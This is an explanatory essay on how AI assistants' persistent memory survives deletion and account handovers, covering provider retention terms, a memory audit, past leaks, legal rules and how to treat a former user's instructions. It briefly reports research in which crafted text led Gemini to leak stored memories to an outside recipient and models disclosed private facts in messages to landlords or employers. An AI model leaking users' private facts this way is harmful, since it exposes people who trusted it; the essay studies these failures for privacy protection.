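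The assistant's own replies come next. In March it told Alice to choose paracetamol over ibuprofen, without naming the drug in the note or giving a reason. A search for that drug's name would miss the reply, but the provenance record shows that the note was in the prompt. The same record leads to a profile that describes Alice as having a heart condition, and to a shopping routine that leaves out certain painkillers. The software should rewrite both from the remaining data, because deleting a few words could leave in place what was inferred from the note.

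Alice later wrote that she had a clotting test on Thursday. No provenance link connects that message to the first one, but a doctor could guess the kind of drug from it. The software can search for related messages and show them to her so she can decide which to delete.

If the assistant is in the middle of a session, it has to restart or replay everything since the drug first came up. The company can then test the deletion by asking which painkiller to buy and comparing the answers with those of an assistant that never had the information. Differences would show that something remains. Similar answers would be good evidence that the deletion worked, but only for the questions the company asked.

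If the provider trained a model on the conversation, it has to retrain the model, try to make the model unlearn the conversation, or rely on limits that it set before training. Alice cannot check any of these herself.

The assistant can no longer delete every copy. Bob still has ibuprofen on his list of things to avoid, and he may not know why. If the assistant e-mailed a pharmacy to refill Alice's prescription, the pharmacy still has the message, and Alice would have to ask the pharmacy to delete it.

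## What deployed assistants keep, delete and have leaked

What Alice can delete from a commercial assistant depends on the controls its maker provides, which can change. In 2026 Anthropic replaced the memory system of its Claude assistant. Under the old system, deleting a conversation also removed what Claude had learned from it, within a day. Under the new one, those memories stay until the user deletes them separately, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The new system also lets users see more of what Claude remembers. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes short files, sorted by topic, that a user can read, correct or delete one at a time.

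### What the companies store, and for how long

The table shows what the companies' own documents said on the dates given. Google and Amazon may have changed their terms since 2025. Muse is Meta's personal agent, and Dots are OpenAI's.

| Assistant and date | What it keeps | What the user can see or delete | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, October 2026 | Chats, saved memories, a memory summary, files, content from connected apps | Each of these, separately; the summary is incomplete | Chats go within 30 days, with exceptions; logs of deleted saved memories may stay for 30 days |
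| Dots, December 2026 | Context from ChatGPT's memory, the user's ways of working, website sign-ins | Settings for the dot's browser, passwords and apps | A sign-in lasts until it expires or the user clears the cookies |
| Claude, August 2026 | Chats, memories by topic, a separate memory for each project | Every topic, singly or all at once | Memories outlast the chats they came from |
| Gemini, late 2025 | Chats, for 18 months by default; saved instructions | Single prompts or whole chats | Chats that human reviewers have read stay for up to three years |
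| Alexa+, late 2025 | Voice recordings and transcripts, until deleted by default; details and documents that users share | Recordings and transcripts, singly or all at once | Alexa may use the data until Amazon has processed the request |
| Muse, September 2026 | Learned details, data and logins from connected services | A log of its actions; a "forget" request; connected services | No period in the launch announcement |

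OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* makes exceptions to the 30-day limit on deleted chats. OpenAI can keep a chat longer for security or legal reasons, and the limit doesn't cover a chat it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Alice sees the chat disappear at once in every case, so she can't tell whether an exception applies.

Private modes leave copies too. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* gives 30 days as Claude's default retention period, though an organisation can set a longer one. The owner of a company account can export these chats.

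The companies also treat health information differently. By default, Claude does not save health, religion, politics and similar subjects to memory. If a user allows this and later changes their mind, Claude removes what it saved. Alice's blood thinner would not normally become a Claude memory, but it would still be in her chat, and on paid plans Claude can search past chats unless the user has switched that off. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory can include sensitive information that a user shares. In ChatGPT's healthcare version, the newer form of memory is off by default, and OpenAI tells customers not to enter protected patient information when it is on.

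### Separate deletions for one fact

Suppose Alice told ChatGPT about her blood thinner, uploaded the prescription, and connected the Gmail account that her pharmacy writes to. To remove the drug's name from ChatGPT, she would have to do all of the following:

- Delete the saved memory, which leaves the sentence in the chat.
- Delete the chat, which does not necessarily delete the memory, and repeat this for any other chat that mentions the drug.
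- Correct the memory summary if the drug appears there.
- Delete the prescription from her file library.
- Disconnect Gmail, which stops ChatGPT from reading more e-mails but leaves the chats in which it used earlier ones.

OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* adds that deleting a memory or a chat does not disconnect an app. The e-mails themselves stay in Gmail.

Some controls that look like deletion leave the source data in place. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a fact but doesn't delete its source. "Delete and turn off memory" erases what the summary shows but keeps the chats, so if Alice later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may learn the same facts from them again. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* points out that users also can't delete one message from a ChatGPT conversation without deleting the whole conversation. Gemini does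 let users delete single prompts.

New features give users more places to check for stored data. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced Computer History, an optional record of what a user does in selected Mac apps and websites. Users delete its items separately, from its own timeline.

### Agents that stay signed in

A dot works between conversations on its own cloud computer. It starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, and learns how its user likes to work. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch announcement. Since 2 December 2026, it has also been able to sign in to websites with its user's saved passwords.

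ChatGPT dots can sign in to websites, but the user must approve each sign-in. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). With the password manager 1Password, the model never sees the password. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) reports that Muse can also use stored logins without seeing them.

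Hiding the password prevents one of the problems in the experiments by So and colleagues, where agents found other people's passwords in their prompts. It protects Alice less if Bob takes over her account, because he doesn't need the pharmacy password if her dot is already signed in to the pharmacy. Muse asks for permission before it sends an e-mail or buys something, but after the takeover it would ask Bob. These approval steps are meant to stop an agent from acting without its user, on the assumption that the user is still the same person.

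Before handing over such an account, Alice would need to delete the memories, clear the cookies and disconnect every app. Ding and colleagues make the general point that a stored login can keep granting access long after its owner meant that access to end.

Meta planned a stronger option for later in 2026, a version of Muse that encrypts the user's data with a key only the user holds. An heir with the login but not the key should then be unable to read the data. If Alice keeps the key on her phone and sells the phone without resetting it, the buyer might get all the data.

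### When an employee leaves or an account changes hands

Companies that use Claude have to turn memory on before their employees can use it, and each employee then manages their own. Owners can't view or edit an employee's memories in the settings, but they may be able to read them in the organisation's standard data exports, which include memory entries. Anthropic's memory page does not cover what happens to the entries when the employee leaves. Since an owner can export a former employee's chats, the memories may well be available too, but Anthropic should say whether they are.

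The system also does not log employees' changes to their own memories, so after someone leaves, neither the company nor the former employee can show what the employee deleted. According to the page, memory follows the organisation's retention policy for chats, but memories also remain when a chat expires. If a company deletes chats after 90 days, it is unclear how long a memory made from one of them lasts. An owner can be sure of erasing a former employee's memories by turning memory off for the organisation, but that permanently deletes everyone else's as well.

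In ChatGPT's Business version, administrators do not automatically get access to members' private conversations. In the Enterprise and Edu versions, authorised administrators may be able to retrieve conversations through a compliance service. OpenAI says that locking a chat does not keep it out of the compliance records. OpenAI's pages on memory and on connected apps don't explain what happens to a departing member's memories. This omission now affects more data, because OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists dots as enabled by default for Enterprise customers.

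The cleanest option for a personal account is to delete it and have the next person open a new one. OpenAI cannot restore a deleted account, and someone can open a new one with the same e-mail address after 30 days. Deleting her account would protect Alice if her employer or e-mail provider later gave her address to Bob. If she had only stopped using the account, Bob might be able to reset its password and see all her chats. The memory pages for ChatGPT and Claude and the announcement of Muse describe no way to transfer an account to another person without its memory.

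### An audit of 2,050 memories

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, by Abhisek Dash and colleagues, examined what ChatGPT had saved about 80 regular users. The users requested their ChatGPT histories under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people obtain the data a company holds on them, and donated the histories to the study. Each user had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. ChatGPT had saved memories for 65 of them, 2,050 in all.

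ChatGPT saved a memory by sending a message to an internal tool called "bio". The chat histories included these messages, so the researchers read the memories there. A user who deleted only the saved memory would presumably have left a second copy in the chat history.

Only 84 of the 2,050 entries followed an explicit request. ChatGPT saved the rest, the 96% mentioned earlier, on its own. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* later found nearly the same share, 95.36%, among 7,051 memory updates. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, so this is not a malfunction.

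The contents are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's policy, which was that ChatGPT would not proactively remember sensitive information. About 28% of the entries contained personal data, such as names. About 7% contained data in the GDPR's special categories, which include health and religion, and 35% of participants had health information in memory. Seven per cent of 2,050 is about 144 entries. Even if all 84 requests had concerned such data, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 of these entries unasked:

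0.07 × 2,050 − 84 ≈ 60

That minimum depends on the labels being correct. GPT-4o assigned them, and they matched those of two human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries. The annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time.

About half of the entries (52%) also recorded something about a person's state of mind, mostly wishes and preferences. One example in the paper describes a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. A buyer of Alice's account could learn such things without reading any of her chats.

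Most entries were accurate. GPT-4o judged that 77% repeated or paraphrased what the user had said and that another 14% followed logically from it. It found weak support for 5% and none for 4%. Some entries may have got low ratings because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o was not given. In other cases, ChatGPT seems to have inferred too much from a message. When a user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved the memory "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported.

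By the paper's own definition, 84% is the average share of a memory's words that appear somewhere in the user's history. The paper's summary describes it instead as the share of memories directly grounded in the user's words. Common words will appear in any long history, so the 77% is the better guide to accuracy.

Dash and colleagues also built a tool that rewrites a question before the user sends it. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting. In a test of only about 36 questions, GPT-4o judged at least 94% of the rewritten versions less revealing. If such a tool worked reliably, it would leave less to delete at a handover.

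The participants, mostly in Europe and the United States, came from a paid research site, so they may not be typical. The audit covered an older form of memory, a list of separate items. ChatGPT's newer memory continually updates a broader summary, which could contain more inferences. Participants donated only the records they still had, so the study could not show whether OpenAI had erased the records they had deleted.

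### Software faults that showed users each other's data

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's chats in their sidebar. OpenAI took the service offline and later traced the fault to an open-source library that connected its servers to a cache, a store of recently used data. Many users' requests shared each connection. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed on the connection, and the next user to make a request could receive it. OpenAI had changed its servers that morning, which sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

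Some users may also have seen the first message of a stranger's new chat. The fault could have exposed the names, e-mail addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the subscribers active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI fixed the library and added a check that cached data belonged to the user requesting it.

Neither the language model nor persistent memory was involved in this leak, as OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT's saved memories until April 2024. But a store of memories could fail the same way. Writing the owner's name in each note would not prevent it, because the data would reach the wrong person's screen without passing through the model.

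In December 2024 Sandeep Hodkasia, a security researcher, found a simpler fault in Meta AI. Each prompt had a number, and Meta's servers did not check whether the person requesting a prompt owned it, so Hodkasia could read other people's prompts and the replies by changing the number. Meta fixed the fault in January 2025 and said it had found no sign of abuse.

The work-management company Asana had a similar problem in 2025 with a connector that let AI assistants read its customers' projects. Asana launched the connector in May and discovered in June that it could have shown one organisation's data to users in another. The problem affected about 1,000 customers.

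No company appears to have confirmed a case in 2025 or 2026 in which a software fault put one user's saved memories into an unrelated person's account. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a stranger's budgeting habit in a user's saved memories would look like an ordinary mistake by the assistant. In 2023, users who saw other people's chat titles could recognise that the titles weren't theirs.

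### The order to keep deleted chats

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. *The New York Times* and other publishers, which were suing the company for copyright infringement, had argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and business customers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface without a no-retention agreement. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

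A deleted chat still disappeared from the user's account, but OpenAI kept a copy in separate storage that it said only a small legal and security team could access. Preserving the chats did not in itself give the publishers access to them.

In October 2025 Judge Wang approved an agreement that ended, as of 26 September, OpenAI's general duty to preserve newly deleted data. OpenAI returned to its usual 30-day deletion period, but it had to keep what it had already preserved and continue preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had identified. Even after the general duty ended, OpenAI could therefore still have held a chat that Alice deleted in June 2025.

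The order didn't make OpenAI break any written promise, since the company's retention terms made an exception for legal obligations. It also didn't reveal any chats to later users. Such a hold puts former users at risk because it preserves data that a later breach or court order could expose.

### Crossings that companies designed

Some data moves between accounts by design. When someone adds accounts to the same Accounts Center, Meta's tool for managing several profiles together, Meta AI remembers what they tell it across those accounts. This is convenient for one person with two profiles. But if Alice gives Bob the login for her shop's account and forgets to separate it from her personal one, Meta AI could reveal to Bob what she told it from her personal account.

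ChatGPT's shared links caused a public dispute in 2025. Users who created a link to a chat could tick a box to let search engines find it, and thousands of these chats turned up in Google searches, some with personal details. OpenAI removed the option on 31 July and worked to get the pages out of search results. The option had worked as described, but many users apparently hadn't understood it.

A company can fix a missing ownership check within hours, and it has every reason to. It will reverse a design choice only if it accepts that the choice was wrong, and it can't end a legal hold by itself.

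### What an outside audit could add

A provider's page is good evidence of which controls exist and what the company has committed to, but it can't show that pressing a delete button actually deletes the data. It can also go out of date. According to OpenAI's page on connected apps in late August 2026, an administrator's synced copy of a data source could stay available to others after one employee disconnected. By 16 October, OpenAI had retired those sync connectors.

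Press reports and company notices establish that particular failures happened. They can't show how often such failures happen, because they include only those that somebody noticed and made public.

Regulators can investigate further than users can. In May 2023 the US government alleged that Amazon had kept written transcripts of children's requests to Alexa after parents had deleted the recordings. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. The parents could not have found the transcripts through the Alexa app, which no longer showed the recordings.

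Users can be just as mistaken about whether memory works at all. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) audited an AI companion that people used for a month. Two of its memory layers never merged new material into what they already held, a fault that was visible only in the system's internal records. The companion kept talking fluently, and participants rated its memory at or above the middle of the scale.

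An auditor with that kind of access could test deletion by planting unique phrases in the chats, memories, files and app content of test accounts, then deleting them with each available control. After 30 days, the auditor would search the provider's databases, logs, caches and backups for the phrases. They could test a handover the same way, by removing an employee from a workspace and giving that employee's address to someone new.

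The number of tests matters. If a deletion fails with probability f, the chance that n independent deletions all succeed is:

(1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of deletions fail, an auditor who tests 300 has about a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so a clean result would be good evidence that the true rate is lower. If 0.1% fail, the auditor would see no failures about 74% of the time, even though a service that handled a million deletions would fail on about a thousand of them. Faults like the one in March 2023 are even harder to catch, because they appear only when two people use the service at nearly the same moment. An auditor would need the provider's records of whose data went to whom to find them.

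## Consent, the law and the assistant's duty to each user

A working delete button doesn't settle who may press it, or what the company may do with Alice's memories if nobody does. Alice's consent is the obvious one to seek, but other people also have an interest in those memories.

### Whose agreement is at stake

| Who | What they have at stake | What their agreement cannot cover |
|---|---|---|
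| Alice, the former user | Facts and habits the assistant learned from her | Secrets that other people told her |
| Bob, the later user | Answers shaped by someone else's settings, and requests of his own that may reach her account | Any use of Alice's private facts |
| People in the memory | Facts about them that they never gave the assistant | Facts about anyone else |
| An employer | Its projects, customers and trade secrets | Its employees' private lives |
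| The provider | Its service and its legal liability | The wishes of any user |

A single record can involve several people. Suppose Alice once asked how to cover for her colleague Carol, who was having surgery. The note that the assistant saved is partly about Alice's workload and partly about Carol's health. Alice may let Bob learn about the workload, but she can't consent to sharing Carol's health information on Carol's behalf, and Carol may not know that the assistant exists.

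### Did Alice agree to this?

The usual argument for reuse is that Alice agreed to memory, so the company may use her memories for Bob. It works only if all of the following are true:

1. Alice agreed that the assistant could store these facts.
2. She knew what it had stored.
3. She agreed to its use for other people.
4. The facts were hers alone to share.
5. She has not withdrawn her agreement.

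A user has often done little to agree to storage, since most assistants have memory on by default. *FORGETMENOT* also found that assistants can store things by accident. In June and July 2026, its researchers posed as invented users in about 3,800 conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. Some of the text they pasted in contained phrases such as "remember", as a forwarded e-mail might. These phrases increased the storage of sensitive details by 25% on Copilot, 15% on Claude and 10% on Gemini, even though a user who pastes in an e-mail to get a summary has not asked the assistant to remember it.

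Alice probably didn't know everything that the assistant had stored either. In the same audit, the memory that users could see contained about 20% less, on average, than the assistants had kept. An assistant can also learn things that its user never told it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is often asked to read messages aloud and could infer that its user has poor eyesight.

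The claim that Alice agreed to its use for other people is the weakest. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes that consent should specify separately what an agent may sense, remember, infer, share, recommend and execute. Alice turned memory on so that she wouldn't have to repeat herself. She agreed to let the assistant remember for her own benefit, and that agreement doesn't cover sharing.

Alice's agreement also can't cover Carol's surgery, and Alice may have tried to withdraw that agreement. *FORGETMENOT* reports that all five assistants still revealed some information from its test accounts, including details about health and self-harm, after the researchers had deleted everything they could. Alice could likewise delete everything she can and never learn that her withdrawal had failed.

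The argument does succeed for any lessons that concern only Alice and that she chooses to pass on at the handover.

### Abandoned data and company property

One reply is that Alice gave up her claim when she sold the device. American law offers some support. In *California v. Greenwood* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that police do not need a warrant to search rubbish that people leave at the kerb, because anyone could have gone through it. A speaker sold with its memory intact looks similar.

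But people who put out rubbish know what is in the bag, while the surveys of former owners found that many sellers think their data is gone. *Greenwood* also concerned only what the police may look at, so it does not give a neighbour who finds Alice's prescription in a bin permission to build a service on it. Alice also could not abandon Carol's data, even if she did abandon her own.

A stronger reply is that work memory belongs to the employer. An employer normally owns what its staff produce, and it needs the project history when someone leaves. It would be unreasonable to let Alice erase a customer's delivery terms just because she typed them in.

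An employer's ownership of the work doesn't extend to the worker's private life, though. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an engineer had used a work messaging account to write to his fiancée and his brother, although his employer banned personal use. The employer read the messages and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life, and that an employer's rules cannot reduce private life at work to zero. Asking Alice to sign a consent form would not solve this. European regulators consider employees' consent mostly invalid, because people who depend on an employer for their income can't easily refuse.

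So the employer can keep the delivery terms and the fact that an API needs ISO dates, but it has no claim to information about Alice's blood thinner, even if she mentioned it on a company laptop.

### Contextual integrity

Consent depends on whether a person agreed. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different test, under which a flow of information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting in which people shared that information. A description of a flow must state five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves.

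Alice may tell her assistant what medication she takes, on the terms that it uses the fact to help with her own health. If the assistant then tells Bob, the subject and the kind of information stay the same, but the recipient and the terms have changed. People who tell a pharmacist they take a blood thinner don't expect the next customer to hear about it. Under the theory, telling Bob is inappropriate regardless of what Alice ticked in a settings menu.

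It also permits disclosures that a rule of strict secrecy would block. If Alice leaves her job, her successor should normally learn that a customer was promised a discount and that Alice made the promise.

The theory is harder to apply where no norms exist yet, since people have long-standing expectations about pharmacists but hardly any about second-hand robots. Surveys can help. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites an earlier study of 300 ChatGPT users, who cared more about safeguards such as anonymisation than about whether the recipient was trustworthy. That would favour passing on lessons without names, although Bob would still know whose they were if he bought the assistant from Alice in person. Critics also worry that the theory protects whatever people are used to. Nissenbaum's response is to judge a new practice by whether it serves the purpose of the setting, such as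 getting patients to speak openly to those who treat them.

### Models that use facts in the wrong setting

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models respect such norms. It used ten invented people with an average of 147 stored facts each, covering health, money, legal trouble and relationships. The models wrote messages on each person's behalf to recipients such as a landlord, a loan officer or an emergency room. On average, a message needed about seven of the facts, and about 84 were inappropriate to include.

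To decide which facts were inappropriate, the researchers had GPT-5 judge each one as three kinds of people would: one who guards their privacy closely, one who weighs drawbacks and benefits, and one who is unconcerned. They counted only cases where all three agreed.

Each model wrote every message five times. The table shows the share of facts that a model revealed at least once to someone who shouldn't have had them, and the share of necessary facts that it included.

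| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

Some of the messages would have been damaging. One told a landlord that the sender's nursing licence had been suspended, and another gave the human resources department the case number of a divorce.

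These percentages measure whether a fact ever gets out, not the chance that any one message leaks something, so they rise with use. Small chances add up, as they do with rare deletion failures. A fact with a 0.1% chance of appearing in each unsuitable message has an 18% chance of getting out at least once in 200 independent messages. With one attempt at each message, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40.

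Telling GPT-5 to share only what was strictly necessary reduced the leaks, but GPT-5 also left out more facts that the recipient needed. Letting a model reason before writing helped, with almost no downside. The wording of the main instructions, that the memories "should be considered" in composing a response, may have made the leaks worse. The people were also invented, and GPT-5 was both a judge of the facts and one of the models tested.

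All these models are old, and later work shows that training can help. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to judge what each setting allows. After 48 tasks, the trained model had leaked fewer than 5% of the facts, compared with about 26% before training. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that further training that looks harmless can break this judgement, so a provider would have to test the model again after each change.

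Current products can also leak stored facts. *FORGETMENOT* reports a proof of concept in which Gemini revealed such facts to an outside e-mail recipient at a rate of 31.9%. The test used text crafted to provoke this, so the rate for ordinary e-mails is probably lower.

In *CIMemories*, the model leaked facts about the current user, whom it was trying to help. Alice is worse off, because by the time Bob arrives she isn't there to notice or object.

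### What European law requires

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. For an assistant whose memory is stored on a company's servers, the controller is usually the provider, or the employer if it runs the assistant for its staff.

Under the principle of purpose limitation, a controller must collect data for stated purposes and may not then use it for incompatible ones. Whether a new purpose is compatible depends on its link to the old one, the setting, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the person, and any safeguards. All of these factors weigh against using Alice's medication to advise Bob. If the company relied on her consent to collect the data, it generally has to ask again before using it for something else. The ISO date, by contrast, isn't personal data once the company separates it from her history.

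Consent has to be specific, informed and given by a clear action, and the regulation's preamble rules out silence and pre-ticked boxes. People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing was. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful. Alice may think of withdrawing only after the sale. If the provider's controls work only on the device, she would then have no way to do it.

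A person can demand erasure if, for example, the data is no longer needed, or they withdraw consent and the controller has no other legal basis for processing it. The controller normally has a month to respond. It must also tell anyone it disclosed the data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The right to erasure has exceptions, for example when the data is needed for legal claims.

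**Data protection by design and by default.** Controllers must build these principles into their systems, and by default they may use only the data that each purpose requires. On a natural reading, an assistant should not carry memories from one user over to the next unless the former user chooses otherwise. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) describes one way to build this, storing each memory with its source and a sensitivity score that rules for forgetting can use.

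**The household exemption.** The regulation does not apply to people acting in a purely personal or household capacity. The EU's Court of Justice reads this narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a church volunteer lost the exemption by writing about her colleagues on a public web page, including one colleague's foot injury. In *Ryneš* (2014), a homeowner lost it because his security camera also filmed the street. Companies that supply the tools for household activities are not exempt.

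### Erasing what a model learned

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting that data out of it, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order the developer to erase part of the training data or, if that isn't enough and the step is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. In 2025, 32 European authorities began a joint check of how organisations handle erasure requests.

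The opinion concerns models rather than persistent memory. Memory is the easier case legally, because a note that Alice takes a blood thinner is plainly personal data and nobody needs to extract it from weights. *FORGETMENOT* quotes draft guidance in which Britain's regulator warned that erasing data from weights "may not be possible without retraining the model" or deleting it altogether.

The United States has no general federal law of this kind, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete models as a penalty for obtaining or keeping data improperly. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook profiles, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it.

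The case closest to Alice's involved Everalbum, a photo storage app that promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them. It also used customers' photos to develop face recognition. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete its former users' photos and the models it had built from customers' photos. In 2022, the company once called Weight Watchers had to delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. The 2023 Alexa settlement bars Amazon from creating or improving its products with voice and location data that customers have asked it to delete.

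These orders cover derived copies, but they punish misconduct by a company, and Alice can't obtain one. If a provider told her that a reset erased everything and then kept the routines it had learned from her, the FTC might treat that like Everalbum's broken promise. If the provider promised nothing, her case would be weaker. California goes further than most states. It gives residents a right to have businesses delete their data, and since 2025 its privacy law has stated that personal information can exist inside an AI system.

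### Where a private sale falls

Suppose Alice sells her home robot to Bob. Both are acting privately, so the GDPR imposes no duties on either of them. If the robot's memory is on the maker's servers, the maker is a controller and owes Alice all the duties above. If a shop buys the robot and resells it, the shop can't claim the household exemption because it is a business.

If everything is stored on the robot and the maker never handles it, there may be no controller. The GDPR's preamble only encourages manufacturers to design products with privacy in mind. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will close part of this gap. From December 2027, makers of new connected products must let users remove all their data and settings permanently, securely and easily. The Act won't help with most products already in people's homes, and somebody still has to delete the data.

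Bob has some duties, at least in England. In the *Spycatcher* case (1988), Lord Goff reasoned that someone who picks up an obviously confidential document in the street, such as a private diary, may have to keep it confidential. An assistant that volunteers Alice's diagnosis puts Bob in much the same position. He could also lose the household exemption if he posts the diagnosis online.

### Whose instructions the assistant should follow

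The law has many rules about Alice's data but very few about her instructions. She may have told the assistant to round costs, to pay the gas bill every month, and never to mention her medication. When Bob takes over, those instructions may still be in memory, probably labeled "the user wants". Ding and colleagues warn that a stored preference can silently set the details of an agent's actions. The things they say designers should track for every record include its authority, meaning what permits it to influence an action.

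This is an alignment problem, because an aligned assistant is supposed to do what people intend, and here two people may want different things done with the same memory. AI companies publish documents on how their models should resolve such conflicts. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* puts faithfulness to human intent first among the Spec's five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec's chain of command has OpenAI set the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

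KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site, describes the main rules in a new part of the Spec on memory. A model should not use or mention context "merely because it is available". It should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference, and preferences it has inferred may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. It should keep what a user said separate from what it concluded, and it must not claim to have deleted something unless it knows that it has. The Spec also requires contextual integrity by name. For example, if a user has told the model that she is pregnant, a draft to her colleagues must not reveal this.

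Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement and character than on rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks this contrast has widened. The constitution sets a very strict standard of honesty that excludes even white lies. Claude may decline to share something, and a business that deploys it can ask it to keep instructions confidential, but Claude should not deny that those instructions exist. The constitution also lets the business give several users different authority, so that one directs the design of a project and another controls its budget, much as in a human organisation.

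Both documents would stop an assistant from lying to Bob or casually revealing Alice's diagnosis, but neither appears to cover a user who has left. OpenAI's ranking puts developers above users but can't settle a conflict between two users. Anthropic's approach depends on a business to assign authority, and nobody assigns it in a private sale. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The pregnancy example fits that description.

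Models also do not always follow written rules. OpenAI tested its models against an earlier version of the Spec and found compliance rates of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The most sensible rule is that Alice's authority to direct the assistant ends when Bob's begins, while her claim to confidentiality continues.

| Alice's standing instruction | What should happen at the handover |
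|---|---|
| Round costs to ten dollars | It lapses, unless Bob chooses it himself |
| Pay the gas bill every month | It stops, and the provider tells Alice |
| Never mention my medication | It remains in force until the record is gone |
| Don't use the left burner, because it leaks gas | It becomes a safety warning to Bob, without her name |

This may discard instructions that Bob would have liked, but asking him takes only a moment, and a wrong guess leaves him with an incorrect claim. The rule also protects him from a hostile former user, who could otherwise give away a smart speaker with an order to forward everything it hears. The software has to apply the rule at the handover, because a model can't determine from the phrase "the user wants" which user wrote it.

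### When Bob asks why his costs are rounded

Suppose the software failed to do this. Bob notices that his claim is for $240 instead of $237.60 and asks why. The assistant has the instruction in memory, marked as coming from an earlier user.

The assistant could correct the total without mentioning the cause, which would protect Alice. An assistant doesn't have to volunteer every explanation, but Bob asked for this one. If the assistant replies that rounding makes figures easier to read, it has invented a reason, which both companies' documents forbid. If it avoids the question, Bob can't look for the same error in his earlier claims. According to KIberblick, the Spec requires full and accurate answers to questions about how a model used context.

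An assistant's replies may reveal a memory they never mention. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) shows that an observer can sometimes work out from such replies whether a particular memory was in a model's prompt.

Under full disclosure, the assistant would tell Bob that Alice Smith, its previous owner, rounds to ten dollars when she plans her budget. Bob would get a complete answer, and Alice would lose little in this case. But full disclosure is a bad general policy, because explaining the painkiller advice the same way would reveal that she takes a blood thinner. Bob needs to know only as much about the source of the error as helps him fix it, and Alice's name and budgeting don't help.

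The assistant can still tell Bob something like, "A setting saved before you started using this assistant rounds costs to ten dollars. I've turned it off, and your earlier claims may need checking." This is true, and Bob can act on it without learning whose setting it was. If he asks whose it was, the assistant can reply that it doesn't share information about earlier users.

Leaving out the former user's name gives only limited protection. If m people used the assistant before Bob and he has no other clues, he has a 1 in m chance of guessing the right one. In a team of 50, that is 2%. After a private sale, m is 1, so he knows it was Alice. An answer that omits the name is therefore suitable only when the setting itself is harmless. "An inherited setting tells me to avoid ibuprofen" would reveal something about Alice's health even without her name. The company has to remove a sensitive record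 before Bob asks anything, because no later answer can be both complete and discreet.

If the record wrongly reads "the user prefers rounding", the assistant will tell Bob in good faith that he asked for it.

### Four handovers

**A resold home robot.** The robot has a map of Alice's home, knows when she is out, and has seen her guests and children, none of whom agreed to this. Almost none of this information is useful to Bob, who bought the robot and lives somewhere else. The maker should treat a new owner as a new account and lock the old memory until Alice releases or erases it. Bob can keep information about the machine itself, such as that a worn wheel pulls it to the left. If the robot learned to open a stiff drawer in Alice's kitchen, the maker can provide that skill to everyone after confirming that it works in other homes or the maker's own workshop. If Bob asks why the robot stops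 at a doorway that isn't there, it is enough for the robot to answer that the habit comes from an earlier setting.

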